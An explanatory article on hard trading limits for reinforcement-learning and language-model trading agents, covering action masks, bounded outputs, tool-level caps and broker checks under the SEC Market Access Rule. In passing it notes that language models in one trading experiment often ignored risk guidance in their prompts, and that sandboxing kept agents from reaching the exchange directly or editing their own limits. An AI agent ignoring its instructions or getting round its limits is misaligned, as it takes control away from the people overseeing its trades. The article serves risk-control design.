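# Hard trading limits inside a learned policy and at broker and exchange gateways

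## How an order passes from a trading agent to the exchange

A trading agent is a computer program that decides when to buy or sell securities and issues the orders itself. Some agents follow rules written by a programmer. Others learn their behaviour from data, so nobody can list in advance every order they might send. One solution is a hard limit, a rule that makes a forbidden order impossible or stops it every time. An internal hard limit applies while the agent is choosing, so the agent never proposes a forbidden order. The broker or exchange enforces an external hard limit after the agent has proposed an order.

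### How an agent learns to trade

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation (the state), takes an action, and receives a number (the reward) that scores the result. It learns a policy π, a rule that assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a in state s. Training makes actions that led to high total reward more likely, in search of the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over an episode, such as one trading day. A trading agent's action is to place an order or not, and its reward is usually some measure of profit. The agent observes prices and its own account but not what other traders plan to do, so its policy acts on only part of the true state.

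Hudson River Trading's *Intern Spotlight* (2026) describes a small example in which interns at the American trading firm trained an agent to move towards a target position over the day, using forecasts of short-term price moves to time its trades. They trained it in a simulator they had built from historical market data. For comparison, they wrote a simple rule by hand that traded steadily when the forecast was favourable, traded everything that remained when time was running out, and otherwise waited. Policies from three learning methods all made more simulated profit than the rule. In one of these policies, however, small changes in the state could produce large changes in the chosen action, which the interns attributed to the policy fitting noise in its training data. This matters for setting limits because a policy can be profitable on average and still produce an odd order in a state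 that looks ordinary.

During training, rewards change the policy's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output. Developers commonly freeze the weights before live use, and after that a loss or a refused order does not change the policy. Either event can affect the next action only if it appears in the next observation, and training has already fixed how the policy responds to that observation.

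A language-model agent's policy comes from a model that its developer has already trained, mostly on text, and the user describes the trading task in words. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, tested ten such agents in simulated trading of the shares in the CSI300, an index of large Chinese companies. At each daily step, the agent received the state of its account, its positions, the results of its last orders and a summary of the constraints. It could call research tools as often as it needed, and then had to submit a list of orders, each stating the share, whether to buy or sell, the size, a confidence level and a short reason.

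### How far such agents trade live

Large financial institutions have mostly kept people in charge of trading decisions. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, completed by 105 firms. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of those firms had deployed AI agents of some kind, 46% had systems that could act within predefined rules, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents to execute trades or expected to within the coming year. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, but other reports support these findings. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, lists JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the firms that do not let AI decide trades on its own.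 Traders gave a similar account to St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, and cited the risk of rogue agents among their reasons.

In September 2026, the American broker Robinhood began offering agents that run on OpenAI and Anthropic models to all of its roughly 29 million customers, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026). More than 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for agents through a more technical version that the company released in the spring. Robinhood reports nearly 30 million agent transactions a day, or about 200 for each of those accounts, so the figure may well include more than completed trades. The brokers eToro and Public and the crypto exchange Coinbase let customers connect their own agents.

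It is much harder to say how many firms run reinforcement-learning policies in live markets, because trading firms rarely publish what they run. The Hudson River Trading results come only from simulation.

### Orders, positions and fills

A market order is an instruction to buy or sell at once at the best prices available. A limit order names the worst price its sender will accept: a limit order to buy at $50 can trade at $50 or lower, and otherwise waits. (The "limit" here is a price that the sender picks, and has nothing to do with a hard limit on the agent.)

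A fill is a trade that completes all or part of an order. An order for 500 shares might fill as 200 shares now and 300 a minute later. An order stays open until it is completely filled, cancelled or refused. A position is the number of shares the trader currently holds. A rejection is a message that the broker or the exchange has refused the order, and it does not change the position.

Open orders complicate any limit on position. A trader with no shares and three open buy orders for 500 shares each has a position of zero but could hold 1,500 shares a second later. A position limit that counts only filled shares would not account for those orders.

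### From the policy to the exchange

An order starts with the policy, which works from whatever information the designers chose to include in the observation. This is typically prices, forecasts, the current position and the time left, and sometimes the limits themselves. An internal limit prevents some orders from being created, usually through an action mask, which is a list of currently allowed actions that the software recomputes at each step. Every other action gets probability zero. Hudson River Trading's interns used a restriction of this general kind when they allowed the agent to trade only towards its target, so that on a given day it could buy or sell a given share, but not both.

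The order then goes to the firm's order system, which turns the policy's output into a message in the format the broker requires and keeps the record of open orders, fills and positions. This system may serve many agents and human traders, so it can hold information that no single policy has, such as the firm's total position in a share. A firm can also place a safety filter here, a component that checks a proposed action and blocks it or replaces it with an allowed one. For example, if the policy proposes an order for 1,500 shares, the filter might pass on an order for 500 instead.

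The order next reaches the broker gateway, where the broker checks it before sending it to a market. In the United States, the Market Access Rule (SEC Rule 15c3-5) requires brokers with market access to run such checks automatically. The broker can see the customer's account and the orders sent through this gateway, but generally not the customer's activity at other brokers or the forecast behind the order. The gateway can pass the order on, reject it (a hard block), or hold it until a person releases it (a soft block). Robinhood's optional confirmation step, which requires the agent to get the user's approval before a trade, has much the same effect as a soft block.

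The exchange has more information about its own market than the agent or broker does, but less about the trader. It has the latest prices and every open order in the share that brokers have sent to it. It does not have the orders waiting on other exchanges, and in the United States the same share often trades on several at once. The exchange usually does not know the customer's total position or whether a person or a policy chose the order, so its checks concern the order and the market around it. One of these checks is the price collar, a range around a reference price. The exchange refuses, reprices or holds an order priced outside that range. An order that the exchange accepts either fills or waits as an open order.

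The exchange reports the result of an order back to the broker, which passes it to the firm's order system. The policy receives it only if the designers have arranged for that. The simulator built by Zhu and colleagues rejected orders that broke position limits or other trading rules, logged the violations, and included the last step's execution results in the agent's next observation. While composing its list of orders, an agent had up to three retries after a violation, and if all of them failed it made no trade that day. The simulator also removed shares that had risen to their daily price limit from the list of candidates to buy before the agent made its choice.

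### Hard limits, penalties and instructions

A reward penalty is a softer way to keep an agent's orders small, though people sometimes call it a limit. It reduces the agent's reward whenever the agent does something its designers want to discourage. Suppose a policy earns the expected profit on each purchase, minus $200 for any order above 500 shares. If the forecast is a rise of 10 cents a share, an order for 1,500 shares is worth $150 − $200 = −$50 and an order for 500 is worth $50, so training favours the small order. If the forecast is a rise of 50 cents, the large order is worth $750 − $200 = $550 and the small one $250. The break-even point is 20 cents, and above it a policy that has learned its task well will exceed 500 shares every time. A bigger penalty raises the break-even point, but it still acts only through training. In a situation the policy rarely met in training, it may propose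 the large order anyway, and the penalty cannot block it.

The Hudson River Trading project combined a fixed restriction with learned behavior. The agent could not break the restriction on the direction of its trades, but it had to learn to reach the full target position by the end of the day. On data from outside the training set, the learned policies sometimes fell short of that target. The interns suggested adjusting the reward to make complete fills more reliable, which might well help but would not guarantee them.

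A written instruction to a language-model agent, such as "never buy more than 500 shares in one order", becomes part of the model's input and makes a large order less likely, but the model can still write one. Zhu and colleagues disguised the share names and dates in their data because instructions had failed to keep models from using outside memory in OracleProto, a forecasting benchmark they cite. The parallel with order size is loose, because a model can check a number against a limit far more easily than it can set aside something it remembers. A current model may follow a plain size instruction nearly always, but a hard limit has to hold for every order.

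### An example in numbers

Suppose a share trades at $50 and an agent's forecasts favour buying 1,500 shares, worth $75,000. Its internal limit, when it has one, is 500 shares an order and 1,000 shares of position, where position includes open orders to buy. The largest purchase the agent can propose is therefore

min(500, 1,000 − shares held − shares in open buy orders).

In this example, the broker caps each order at 1,000 shares. The exchange's collar is 5% either side of $50, so it rejects any order priced below $47.50 or above $52.50. Real brokers and exchanges each run more than one check.

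The table treats each layer separately, as if the order had reached it. All the orders are limit orders to buy, and no other orders are open.

| Order | Internal limit | Broker's cap | Exchange's collar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 shares at $50, none held | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| 800 shares at $50, none held | **Stops** (over 500) | Allows | Allows |
| 1,500 shares at $50, none held | **Stops** (over 500) | **Stops** (over 1,000) | Allows |
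| 400 shares at $50, 800 held | **Stops** (position would be 1,200) | Allows | Allows |
| 500 shares at $50, 1,000 held | **Stops** (position would be 1,500) | Allows | Allows |
| 400 shares at $53, none held | Allows | Allows | **Stops** (above $52.50) |
| 1,500 shares at $53, none held | **Stops** (over 500) | **Stops** (over 1,000) | **Stops** (above $52.50) |

If an agent without the internal limit sends a single order for 1,500 shares at $50, the broker rejects it. If the agent instead splits the purchase into three orders of 500, all three pass the broker and the exchange, and it ends up with the full 1,500 shares. With the internal limit, the agent can buy 500 shares, then another 500, and has to stop at 1,000. The internal limit covers only the number of shares, so an order for 400 shares at $53, perhaps the result of a faulty price feed, passes it. In this example, only the exchange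 checks the price.

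## Limits built into the agent's choice of actions

Designers can build a limit into an agent's choice of actions in three main ways. If the agent picks from a list of orders, an action mask can remove the forbidden ones. If it outputs an order size as a number, a formula can keep that number within a range. If a limit covers several orders at once, a final step can replace the network's output with the nearest allowed combination.

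### Removing orders from a menu

At each step, the policy's neural network computes a score z(a) for every action a on the menu. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp(z(a)) / Σ_b exp(z(b))

The sum runs over all actions b on the menu. A mask adds a function m(a, s), which equals 1 if action a is allowed in state s and 0 if it is not:

π_m(a | s) = m(a, s) · exp(z(a)) / Σ_b m(b, s) · exp(z(b))

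A forbidden action gets probability zero, and the allowed actions keep their relative odds. Programmers usually do this by overwriting the forbidden action's score before applying the softmax. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (Stappert, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) sets the score to minus infinity. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) uses a large negative number such as −100,000,000, whose exponential a computer rounds to zero.

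Suppose the agent can buy 1,500 shares, buy 500, hold or sell 500, and the network gives all four actions the same score. Each action then has a probability of 1/4. If orders are limited to 500 shares, the mask removes the first action and the other three each have a probability of 1/3.

The mask also changes what the network learns. Huang and Ontañón studied policy-gradient methods, which adjust the scores after each action in proportion to the return that followed. For a return of 1, the gradient is 1 minus its probability for the chosen action's score, and minus its probability for every other action's score. If the agent chose to buy 500 shares, the numbers are:

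| Action | Probability, no mask | Probability, mask | Gradient, no mask | Gradient, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 1,500 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Buy 500 | 0.25 | 0.33 | +0.75 | +0.67 |
| Hold | 0.25 | 0.33 | −0.25 | −0.33 |
| Sell 500 | 0.25 | 0.33 | −0.25 | −0.33 |

The masked score receives a gradient of zero. Huang and Ontañón proved that the masked column is the correct gradient for the masked policy: in any given state the mask either leaves a score alone or replaces it with a constant, and training can differentiate through both. But a zero gradient also means that nothing teaches the network to give the forbidden order a low score. The score may still drift, because the network uses the same weights for other actions and other states. (Training without a mask has problems of its own, including the one that gives *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient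 Algorithms* (2026) its title.)

A programmer can easily overlook the case where a mask forbids every action. If the mask sets forbidden scores to minus infinity, calculating the probabilities then means dividing zero by zero. Using a large negative number is worse, because all the scores are then equal and the agent picks a forbidden order at random. Always allowing "hold" avoids both problems.

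Combining masks can also leave a limit unenforced. Stappert and colleagues describe a joint rule, which allows an action only if both masks allow it, and a priority rule, which applies the second mask only in states where the first forbids nothing. Hard limits need the joint rule. In the example, the order-size mask forbids buying 1,500 shares in every state, so a position mask ranked below it would never apply under the priority rule.

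### Keeping an order size within a range

Some policies output the order size directly. The network's raw output u can be any number, so designers pass it through a function that has a maximum and a minimum. A common choice is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and equals 0 at u = 0. For a limit of 500 shares in either direction, the formula is

order = 500 · tanh(u),

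where a positive number is a purchase and a negative number a sale. After rounding towards zero, u = 0.5 gives an order to buy 231 shares and u = 3 gives 497. No value of u gives more than 500.

The range can change from step to step. Let B be the largest purchase the limits now allow and S the largest sale. The order is B · tanh(u) when u is positive and S · tanh(u) when it is negative. If the agent holds 700 shares, has no open orders and may hold at most 1,000, B is 300 and S is 500. A single tanh rescaled to run from −500 to 300 would also respect the limits, but u = 0 would then mean a sale of 100 shares instead of a hold.

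Many training methods add random noise to the output so that the agent tries different actions. The noise must be added before the tanh. If it is added afterward, 50 shares of noise can turn an order for 497 shares into one for 547, which is over the limit. The tanh also flattens near the limit. At u = 3 its slope is about 1% of its slope at zero, so a policy that has drifted to the maximum order size gets only a weak training signal to reduce it.

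### Replacing an order with the nearest allowed one

A range works for one order at a time, but some limits apply to a whole set of orders, such as a cap on the total value of the day's purchases. For these, designers can use projection, which replaces the raw output with the closest allowed action. In the notation of Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, slightly simplified, the executed action is

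ã = argmin over allowed â of dist(a, â),

where a is the raw output and dist is some measure of distance.

With one stock and a 500-share cap, projection turns 1,500 shares into 500. With two stocks, the result also depends on how distance is measured, so whoever chooses the measure makes part of the trading decision. Suppose the cap is $50,000 in total and the raw output is $60,000 of stock A and $20,000 of stock B. Moving to the nearest allowed point by straight-line distance takes $15,000 off each, leaving $45,000 of A and $5,000 of B. Scaling both down by the same proportion leaves $37,500 and $12,500. Both results respect the cap, but the first changes the ratio of A to B from 3:1 to 9:1.

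Krasowski and colleagues place masking before the agent's choice and projection after it. In trading, a projection can count as an internal limit if it is the last layer of the policy, because the policy then outputs only allowed orders and training can take the layer into account. The same calculation in the firm's order system is a safety filter, because the policy has already proposed the forbidden order. In both places, many different raw outputs lead to the same executed order, which can cause action aliasing.

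The guarantee in this line of work depends on a model of the system, which Krasowski and colleagues require to cover everything relevant to safety. The model may rule out some safe actions, but it must rule out every unsafe one. All the methods they tested stayed safe on two standard control tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor drone, and engineers can write down the physics of both. A position limit can be modelled in a similar way, because software can assume that every open buy order will fill. A limit on losses is much harder to guarantee, because nobody has a dependable upper bound on how far a price can move before the agent's next trade.

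### What information the limit needs

Suppose an agent holds 400 shares, has open orders to buy another 400, and may hold at most 1,000. The open orders leave room for only 200 more shares, so the mask has to remove "buy 500", even though that order would pass a check based on the current position alone. An agent with a bounded output could still buy 200, but the four-action menu has no order of that size. If the firm also forbids selling shares it does not own, the mask has to remove "sell 500" as well, leaving only "hold".

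The software therefore has to count an order from the moment the agent sends it until the exchange confirms that it has filled, lapsed or been cancelled. It must keep counting the order after the agent asks to cancel it, because the order may fill before the request arrives. The software also cannot subtract open sell orders, because they may never fill.

Even a correct mask can account only for the data it receives. It usually has no record of other desks' exposure, so ten agents that each stay within 1,000 shares can together hold 10,000. If the software drops an order from its list before a late fill arrives, the filled shares appear neither as a position nor as an open order. If the position record shows zero when the agent holds 800 shares, the mask will allow another 500. A mask also can't prevent errors in the code that runs after the policy. That code might resend an order for 500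 shares because the first confirmation was slow, or read "500" as 500 lots of 100 shares and send an order for 50,000.

A price change can also breach a limit without any order. With a $50,000 limit, a position of 1,000 shares at $50 is exactly at the limit, and a rise to $55 takes it to $55,000. A mask can then block further purchases, but it does not bring the position back under the limit unless it also forces a sale.

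### What masking did in a strategy game

In the best-known test of masking, Huang and Ontañón (2020) trained agents to collect resources in µRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. An agent earned one point when a worker picked up a resource and another when the worker brought it back to base. Each game lasted at most 200 steps. To act, the agent had to choose a square containing the unit it wanted to move, then the type of action and its details. It usually had only two usable units, so a random choice of square was valid 2 times in 16 on the smallest map (4 × 4 squares) and 2 times in 576 on the largest (24 × 24).

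They compared four strategies. The first was a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point for each invalid action. The second was masking, with the gradient shown above. The third, "naive" masking, used the mask to choose actions but computed the gradient as if there were no mask. The fourth was to train agents with a mask and test them without it. The mask covered only the choice of the agent's own unit and the unit to attack, so even masked agents could get other details wrong.

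The results below are averages over four training runs on the largest map. A return of 40 counted as solving the task.

| Strategy | Return | Invalid unit choices per game |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 40.00 | Impossible |
| Naive masking | 38.50 | Impossible |
| Penalty of 0 | 0.50 | 197.7 |
| Penalty of 0.01 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Penalty of 0.1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Penalty of 1 | 0.00 | 49.7 |
| Mask removed after training | 17.37 | 150.1 |

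With a penalty of zero, nearly all of the agent's 200 actions were invalid. Penalties of 0.01 and 0.1 stopped the invalid choices, but those agents didn't learn the task and collected almost nothing. Penalties could work when valid actions were easy to find. On the smallest map, an agent with a penalty of 0.01 also reached 40, though one with a penalty of 1 still scored zero.

Masking helped mainly by getting the agent to its first reward sooner. On the largest map, the agent took 0.07% of the training period to reach that reward with a mask and at least 1.4% with any of the penalties. Naive masking got nearly the same final return as proper masking but needed 49% of the training period to solve the task, compared with 18%, and its policy changed much more sharply from one update to the next.

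These numbers probably overstate how much masking would improve a trading agent's performance. Most orders on a trading menu are allowed most of the time, so an unmasked agent would not have to search through hundreds of invalid actions to find a valid one. The result with the mask removed is more relevant to trading. Return fell from 40 to about 17, and about 150 actions a game were invalid, as expected from the zero gradient. The agents kept some useful behaviour but had not learned the rule that the mask enforced. A firm that trains with a mask therefore has to keep it running in live trading, and loses the limit if an engineer copies the trained network into a new system without the mask.

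Masking has since become a standard tool. Stappert and colleagues tested it on three problems from operations research. The closest to a position limit was managing peaks in electricity use, where the agent could switch equipment off only a limited number of times. Without a mask, the agent never learned to manage the load. They also found that an overly strict mask can lower performance by ruling out good actions. A tight trading limit could well do the same, though a firm might accept that for the sake of safety.

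Designers usually write masks by hand, but Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to work out which actions are allowed. Their method substantially reduced violations, but it is weaker than a hard limit because the mask is wrong whenever the network misjudges the state. It is meant for inputs such as images, from which the relevant facts are hard to extract. A trading firm already stores positions and open orders as numbers, so it has little reason to learn this kind of mask.

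### Masks in trading systems

*Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (Saidd, 2026) describes a simulated currency-trading system with a legal-action mask. The agent trades one currency pair and has ten actions. It can hold, open a position in either direction, add to a winning or losing position, reduce it, close it or reverse it. Holding is always legal. At every step, the software recomputes which actions are legal from the direction of the current position, the free margin (money in the account that is not already backing a position) and the number of times the agent has added to the position. For example, the agent can open a position only if it has none and has enough free margin.

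Saidd's agents use Q-learning, in which a network estimates the total future reward of each action and the agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate. The mask restricts both this choice and the random actions tried during training to legal actions. Each estimate depends partly on the best action available at the next step, and the mask restricts that to legal actions too. Otherwise the agent could learn to value a position for profits from orders it would never be allowed to place. The agent also receives the mask as part of its observation. The simulator adds a safety filter behind the mask by checking each action again before executing it and replacing it with a hold if it is illegal or the margin is insufficient.

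On hourly euro–dollar prices from 2022 to 2024, the ten-action agent returned 57.1%, with a maximum drawdown of 2.3%. A three-action version returned 33.2%, with a maximum drawdown of 0.3%. These figures come from a single training run and were measured on the training data. Both versions had a mask, so the comparison shows the effect of having more actions, not the effect of masking. The simulation had no delays, partial fills or other currency pairs drawing on the same margin, so Saidd did not test the mask with late or incomplete data.

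Two other trading studies did measure the effect of masking, though neither used it to limit risk. Wu and Li (2026), in *Dynamic Action Space Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Trading Execution*, trained agents to sell a large block of shares in pieces. The agents started with 1,000 combinations of price and size, plus the option to wait. Every 50 rounds of training, the software removed combinations that had performed poorly by setting their value to minus infinity, as a risk mask would. On historical data for eight Shanghai stocks, this improved the prices obtained relative to the market average by between 0.6% and 37.6%, with gains for every stock under all three learning methods. Part of the gain may come from the method's other changes to how the software explored actions and which past examples the agent learned from. The simulation assumed that the agent's own orders did not affect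 other traders, which is doubtful for large blocks.

*Machine Learning Enhanced Multi-Factor Quantitative Trading* (2025) tested a model that ranks stocks and builds a portfolio, and does not appear to use reinforcement learning. Its mask removed stocks that nobody could buy because they had hit their daily price limit, much as the simulator built by Zhu and colleagues did. On synthetic data, removing the mask cut the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, from 2.05 to 1.61, and increased the largest fall from a peak from 12.0% to 18.3%. A developer who looked only at forecast accuracy would still have dropped the mask, because the model's forecasts looked more accurate without it. Stocks at their limit have high returns that are easy to predict, so the model got better at forecasting profits that were impossible to earn.

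None of the three studies compares a trading policy trained under a masked risk limit with the same policy trained without one.

### Internal limits for language-model agents

A language-model agent places an order by writing text that calls a tool, rather than by scoring a menu of orders. The tool is a function that the agent's designers have provided, and the call includes details such as the share and the quantity. Only the tool's code can turn this text into an order, so the tool is the natural place for an internal limit. If the code can create orders of at most 500 shares, the agent cannot place a larger one, whatever the model writes. A sentence in the prompt that forbids larger orders is not an internal limit, because it only instructs the model.

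The tool can also make a larger order impossible to write, for example by offering only a fixed list of sizes. Some model interfaces enforce such a list as the model writes by giving probability zero to any word fragment that would break the required format. This is the masked softmax again, applied to text. A simpler tool accepts any number and returns an error above 500. This blocks oversized orders, but the model may spend time on calls that fail. Neither version enforces a position limit unless the tool also calculates, before each order, how much more the limit allows.

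The tool must also be the agent's only route to the market. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on real events, for 57 days in early 2026. The software capped each market at 15% of the account's value and checked that the agent could pay for every trade. The models could use only approved tools and had no access to a command line or files, which an agent might have used to contact the exchange directly or edit its own limits. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites this experiment as evidence for limits in code, because the cap and the payment check held while the models frequently ignored guidance about risk in their prompts. Newer models may follow such guidance better. Even with these limits, all six models lost between 16% and 31%.

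Wang and colleagues' own system, Raven-Agent, takes the choice of order size away from the model altogether. The model estimates the probability p that a contract will pay out $1, and ordinary code computes the stake from that estimate, the contract's price q and the money available W:

stake = ¼ · (p − q) / (1 − q) · W, or zero if p is below q.

With p = 0.6, q = 0.5 and W = $10,000, the stake is $500. Even at p = 1, or complete certainty, the stake is at most a quarter of the money, and further caps can reduce it. Raven-Agent then checks each order against five hard limits. Three cap the size of a trade, total exposure and exposure to any one event. The other two close a position that has lost too much and stop new trades when the whole account has fallen too far. In a replay of 58 past trades with every stake set at $10, these and other filters reduced the loss from 10.7% to 4.7%. The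 sample is too small to tell how much of the reduction was luck.

Other designs check the order after the model has chosen it. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) proposes writing limits in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. If an order is too large, its proof fails and the gateway rejects it. This is a hard limit, but it is a safety filter rather than an internal limit. In some prototypes, a language model translates a firm's written risk policy into executable limits. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that this adds unpredictability to a layer that should be predictable. A firm can reduce the problem by translating the policy once and having a person check the resulting numbers before anyone uses them.

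Hard limits are far from universal among available agents. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, examined 26 language-model systems for trading options, contracts that give the right to buy or sell a share at a set price. They gave full marks for a safeguard only if code, configuration or the platform enforced it outside the model. A rule in the prompt, or one that the agent could switch off, earned partial marks. Of the 22 systems able to place orders, 10 earned full marks for a pre-trade limit. The scores rest on public code and documents, so some systems may have undocumented limits. One of the strongest designs, a small project called alpaca-options-agent, is very close to an action mask, because fixed code first selects the trades that meet its risk rules and the model can only decline them.

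Two of their findings show that a limit can exist without protecting anyone. The broker Webull's interface for agents included code to limit the size and value of orders, but the functions that checked option orders never called it. Four of the 13 systems where losses could be unlimited had a working cap on order size. An agent that sells a call option without owning the share must deliver that share at the agreed price however high the market goes, so even one contract within the cap has no maximum loss.

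## Checks at the broker under the SEC Market Access Rule

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010, and brokers had to comply by July 2011. The rule applies equally to orders from people and programs.

### Why the SEC adopted the rule

Only registered brokers can be members of a US stock exchange, and each member is legally responsible for all trading under its identifier. By 2010, many brokers were letting customers such as hedge funds send orders under the broker's identifier. These orders passed through the broker's systems on their way to the exchange under direct market access, but bypassed them under sponsored access, which was faster. Some brokers ran no checks on sponsored orders, which traders called unfiltered or "naked" access.

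The SEC (2010) was concerned that such a broker might not know what customers were doing under its identifier and had no way to stop them. Some brokers relied on customers' assurances that they had suitable controls. The SEC gave the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. After two minutes, it has sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. A person watching a screen could easily take that long to notice the problem and act, so the SEC required automated checks that run before each order goes out.

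The SEC proposed the rule in January 2010. It later cited the "flash crash" of May 6, when US markets fell more than 5% in minutes and then recovered, as an example of how quickly prices could move. Some commenters wanted the rule to focus on unfiltered access, which they considered the main danger. The SEC applied it to every kind of market access, including a broker's trading for its own account, because a malfunction or a typing error can happen in any of them. A trading firm that is a broker must therefore check the orders from its own learned policies.

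The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that the rule covers securities, including shares, options and bonds, but not futures contracts. The rule also covers only orders that go to an exchange or to an alternative trading system, a private market that matches buyers and sellers. Many retail orders go to neither. The SEC noted in a June 2026 proposal that retail brokers send most orders that can trade immediately to wholesalers, which usually fill them from their own accounts. The rule does not appear to require a check on an order filled this way, including one from an agent trading through a retail broker such as Robinhood, although a broker can choose to run the same checks on every order.

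### What the rule requires

The rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of market access. It sets no dollar amounts or percentages, so two brokers can set very different limits for the same agent if each can justify its choice.

The financial checks begin with a limit on total exposure. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) says a broker's controls must "prevent the entry of orders that exceed appropriate pre-set credit or capital thresholds". Credit thresholds apply to customers and capital thresholds to the broker's own trading. The broker must set a total limit for each customer and, where appropriate, lower limits for particular sectors or securities. The SEC's staff expect a broker to be able to show why it chose a threshold, how the threshold meaningfully limits exposure and how the broker checks that it is still suitable.

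A credit threshold, like a position limit, has to cover open orders, so the broker counts each order when it enters the market. If the threshold is $100,000 and an agent sends five orders worth $25,000 each, the broker rejects the fifth, even if none of the first four has filled.

Some commenters objected that many strategies place far more orders than they expect to fill. The SEC therefore lets brokers discount open orders, using a model of how likely they are to fill. If the model predicts that one order in five will fill, a $25,000 order counts as $5,000, and 20 such orders fit under a $100,000 threshold. If all 20 fill, the customer has $500,000 of shares. The SEC requires brokers that use such models to keep checking their accuracy. This is particularly important for a learned policy, because a newly trained version might offer better prices and its orders might fill far more often than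 those of the version whose history the broker used to build the model.

A broker can also divide a customer's limit between markets. In the SEC's example, a customer with a $1 million limit and access to five markets gets $200,000 at each. The broker can't move an unused $100,000 from one market to another, because it has to assume at each market that the customer has reached the limit at all the others. This is less flexible than a single running total, but it keeps the customer within the overall limit when the markets' checks don't share data.

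A second group of financial checks is meant to catch mistakes. The broker must reject orders that "exceed appropriate price or size parameters", either individually or over a short period. In one of the SEC's examples, a person means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a credit threshold would not distinguish between them. A price check would stop the second one because its price is a thousand times too high.

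The broker must also check for duplicate orders, which are harder to identify. An agent that splits a purchase of 1,500 shares into three orders of 500 can send exactly the same messages as a faulty program that meant to buy 500 shares but sent the order three times. Commenters worried that brokers would reject genuine orders. The SEC replied that brokers should consider the type of customer, its trading patterns and its order history. If the customer uses a learned policy, retraining may make that history a poor guide.

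Before sending an order, the broker must also check that it meets every legal and exchange requirement that applies at that stage. For example, the order must not breach a trading halt, and it must be marked as a short sale if the customer is selling borrowed shares. The broker must also block orders in securities that it or the customer may not trade. A firm might restrict trading in a company's shares because it has confidential information about the company.

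Only people and accounts the broker has authorised may use its market access. If a customer replaces an approved agent's policy with a new one under the same login, this check alone will not detect the change. The rule also requires the broker's surveillance staff to receive reports of completed trades immediately. They do not have to investigate possible manipulation at once, but they have the information to respond to a problem.

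At least once a year, the broker must review how well its controls work and document the result. Its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. The broker must also keep direct and exclusive control of the required checks, with limited exceptions.

### One order through a gateway

In the opening example, the broker's only check was a cap of 1,000 shares per order. Suppose its gateway also has the checks in the table below, and a policy without an internal limit proposes buying 1,500 shares at $50. The firm's order system sends the gateway a message containing the account, stock, side (buy or sell), quantity, order type, limit price and an identifier. The gateway compares these fields with its settings and records.

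The gateway in this example stops at the first failed check. Real gateways can run their checks in a different sequence. The last column shows what happens if the agent instead sends three 500-share orders within a second and the first two have passed.

| Check | Information used | Setting | One order for 1,500 | Third order for 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Account and login | Must be authorised | Passes | Passes |
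| Security | Share, restricted list, trading halts | Must be tradable | Passes | Passes |
| Price | Limit price and market price | Within 10% of market | Passes | Passes |
| Size | Quantity | At most 1,000 shares | **Fails** | Passes |
| Repetition | Account's orders in the past second | At most 5 identical orders | Not reached | Passes (3 orders) |
| Credit | This order, open orders and fills | At most $100,000 | Not reached | Passes ($75,000) |

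The gateway rejects the order for 1,500 shares and sends the firm's order system a message with the order's identifier and a reason, such as "maximum order size exceeded". The order does not reach the exchange or count towards the credit threshold.

When an order passes, the gateway should add it to the running totals before checking the next one. Otherwise two orders that arrive almost together could both use the same remaining credit. After three orders, each for 500 shares at $50, the total is $75,000. A fourth brings it to exactly the $100,000 limit and passes, and the gateway rejects a fifth. If the exchange confirms the cancellation of an open order, the gateway can subtract that order's value from the total. A fill at the order's limit price leaves the total unchanged, because the open order becomes a position of the same value.

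A market order has no limit price, so the gateway needs a price from elsewhere to calculate the order's value. It might use the best current offer to sell or the price of the last trade. If that data is missing or out of date, the price check and the credit check can give the wrong result. The gateway therefore needs either a second source of prices or a rule that stops market orders when it has no reliable price.

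The size check in the table is a hard block, so nobody can release the order for 1,500 shares, though the customer can send a smaller one. If the broker instead put a soft block on orders above 1,000 shares and a hard block on orders above 2,000, the gateway would hold the 1,500-share order and alert an employee, who could review the account, contact the customer and decide whether to send it.

The price may move before the employee releases a held order. If the agent's software treats the lack of a reply as a failure, it may also send another order for 1,500 shares, and the employee might release both. In this example, the credit threshold would prevent that because the two orders together are worth $150,000, but only if the gateway counted the first order while holding it.

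A soft block stops the agent from sending a large order on its own, as long as the agent cannot approve the order's release. The order can still reach the market if an employee approves it by mistake or out of habit.

### What FINRA found in practice

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees US brokers, examines how firms apply the rule. The chapter *Market Access Rule* in FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes weaknesses in firms' controls but does not give the number of firms that had each one.

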